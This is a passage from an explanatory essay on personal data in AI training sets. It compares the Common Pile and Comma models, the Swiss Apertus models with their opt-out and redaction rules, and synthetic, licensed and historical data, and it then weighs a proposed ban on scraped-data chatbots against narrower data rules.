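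The larger problem, as Qwen3's lead shows, is the limited quantity of openly licensed text. To reach a trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat many sources six times, and for two trillion they repeated some up to 16 times. They warn that so much repetition may bring diminishing returns. It probably also increases memorisation, including of any personal details still in the text. The supply is growing, though, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

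*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces the main successor so far, TinyComma, a smaller model with 1.8 billion parameters trained entirely on the Common Pile. It did better than other models of its size trained on openly licensed text, but worse than the original Comma models.

### Why an open licence doesn't remove personal data

An open licence usually comes from a text's author, not from the people the text is about. Court decisions name the parties, patents name inventors, and parliamentary records report what people said about one another. Many open licences even require anyone who reuses a text to name its author.

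The Common Pile also contains discussions among ordinary people, including questions and answers from Stack Exchange, comments on GitHub, and chat logs from the Ubuntu software community going back to 2004. Some of it comes from Common Crawl. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 of its crawls for openly licensed pages, then checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand. The pages they kept make up about 9% of Comma's training mix.

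To protect people's privacy, Kandpal and colleagues replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders, but they left names in. They also skipped this step for some sources, such as documents from the US Government Publishing Office, which can concern living people. The Common Pile therefore addresses many copyright complaints well but only partly addresses Amnesty's complaint about privacy.

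### Apertus, a more careful way to scrape

The Swiss model Apertus takes a different approach, using text from the web, which made it possible to train on far more data. Its developers, mainly at two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens, over 30 times the size of the filtered Common Pile. According to the project's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the English web datasets all come from Common Crawl.

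The developers went further than most in respecting opt-outs. They collected the robots.txt files of the largest websites as of January 2025 and removed every page from sites that refused AI crawlers, even if the site had allowed them when Common Crawl copied the page years earlier. This reduced the English text by about 8% and the text in other languages by 4%. They treated pages from sites with no robots.txt file as usable.

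They also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with placeholders. Telephone numbers aren't on this list, so Nora Vell's number could have stayed in the data along with her name.

To limit memorisation, the model's developers never trained it to predict about one in every 50 tokens in the text, which makes it less able to reproduce a long passage word for word. This method is less effective at preventing memorisation of short details. If each digit of a ten-digit telephone number is one token with a 2% chance of being excluded, there is an 82% chance that the model is trained to predict every digit.

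Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, continued training both models on more text and added images and audio. The table gives average scores for the smaller version and two competitors of similar size, before the final training that turns a model into a chatbot:

| Tests | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 66.9 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
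| Factual knowledge | 43.8 | 43.5 | 42.1 | 60.1 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code | 34.0 | 53.1 | 45.5 | 71.9 |
| Tasks in several languages | 50.3 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 48.3 |

Apertus is competitive with Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024, and leads in the multilingual tests. But it is far behind Qwen3.5 in knowledge and reasoning. The larger Apertus 1.5 scores 58.3 on reasoning, mathematics and code, compared with 82.8 for a Qwen3.5 model less than half its size. These comparisons leave out the models behind the leading chatbots.

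The privacy rules probably explain little of this gap. The opt-outs removed only a small share of the text, and the smaller model's score on reasoning, mathematics and code rose by 19 points between versions while the rules stayed much the same. Differences in computing power, data selection and training methods are more likely causes. This weakens the claim that a company must ignore opt-outs or keep email addresses to build a good model.

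The new version also shows the limits of such care. Xu and colleagues had robots.txt records for only some of the websites in one large collection of images and text. Keeping only images from those sites would have discarded about 96% of the collection, so they instead excluded only sites known to have opted out, which removed about 2%. Some other image datasets didn't record which page an image came from, so the researchers couldn't check for opt-outs. They also used larger models to write the step-by-step reasoning in some training examples, so Apertus learned indirectly from data that its developers can't inspect.

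Amnesty's ban would cover a chatbot based on Apertus under the press release's definition of unlawful scraping, but probably not under the formal recommendation's.

### Licensed, synthetic and historical data

Developers can also pay for data. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the text in a large training set would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. Google could afford that, but a university could not. Like open licences, paid licences come from authors and publishers, not from the people whose personal data the text contains.

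Synthetic data is cheaper. One model can write thousands of pages about invented piano teachers, and another can learn from them what such pages usually look like without being trained on Nora Vell's number. But the model that writes the pages has usually been trained on scraped text. Kandpal and colleagues excluded AI-generated text because it isn't clear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed material.

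The most radical option is to train only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose main training text stops in 1913, and compares it with Talkie, whose training text stops in 1930. Text that old contains almost nothing about people alive today, but it also doesn't cover computers or antibiotics, so a model trained only on it can't replace ChatGPT.

### The case for and against a ban

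The best argument for a ban is that other penalties let companies keep what they gained from scraping. A regulator may take years to impose a fine, and a court may then annul it, as happened in Italy. Meanwhile, the company sells the product and uses the income to build the next one. Companies would find the threat of losing the product much harder to ignore than a fine. The FTC's cases show that regulators can make companies give up models, and the Common Pile and Apertus show that removing some kinds of personal data is practical even for public research projects.

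However, a ban would take away tools that many people use to write, translate, study and program, and the substitutes are weaker. It would also do little for Nora Vell. Omnia would lose its chatbot but could keep its copy of her page, because Amnesty doesn't ask companies to delete data they have already collected.

The ban could also strengthen the largest companies. Meta and Google could keep training on what their own users post and type, because they don't have to scrape it. The "standalone" limit would also help them, since Google could move its model into its office software, while a start-up with only a chatbot would have nothing left to sell. A broad ban might also remove Apertus, which Xu and colleagues present as an alternative to dependence on a few providers, because it could hardly exist without Common Crawl.

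A narrower rule would avoid much of this damage. States could require developers to remove telephone numbers, identity documents and similar details before training any new model, and to give regulators the access they need to check. The rule would need to cover every product that uses the model, and it would need to apply to data from a company's own users as well as scraped data. Because companies replace their models often, most users would move to compliant ones without losing a product they rely on. Regulators could then reserve withdrawal and deletion for companies that refuse to comply.
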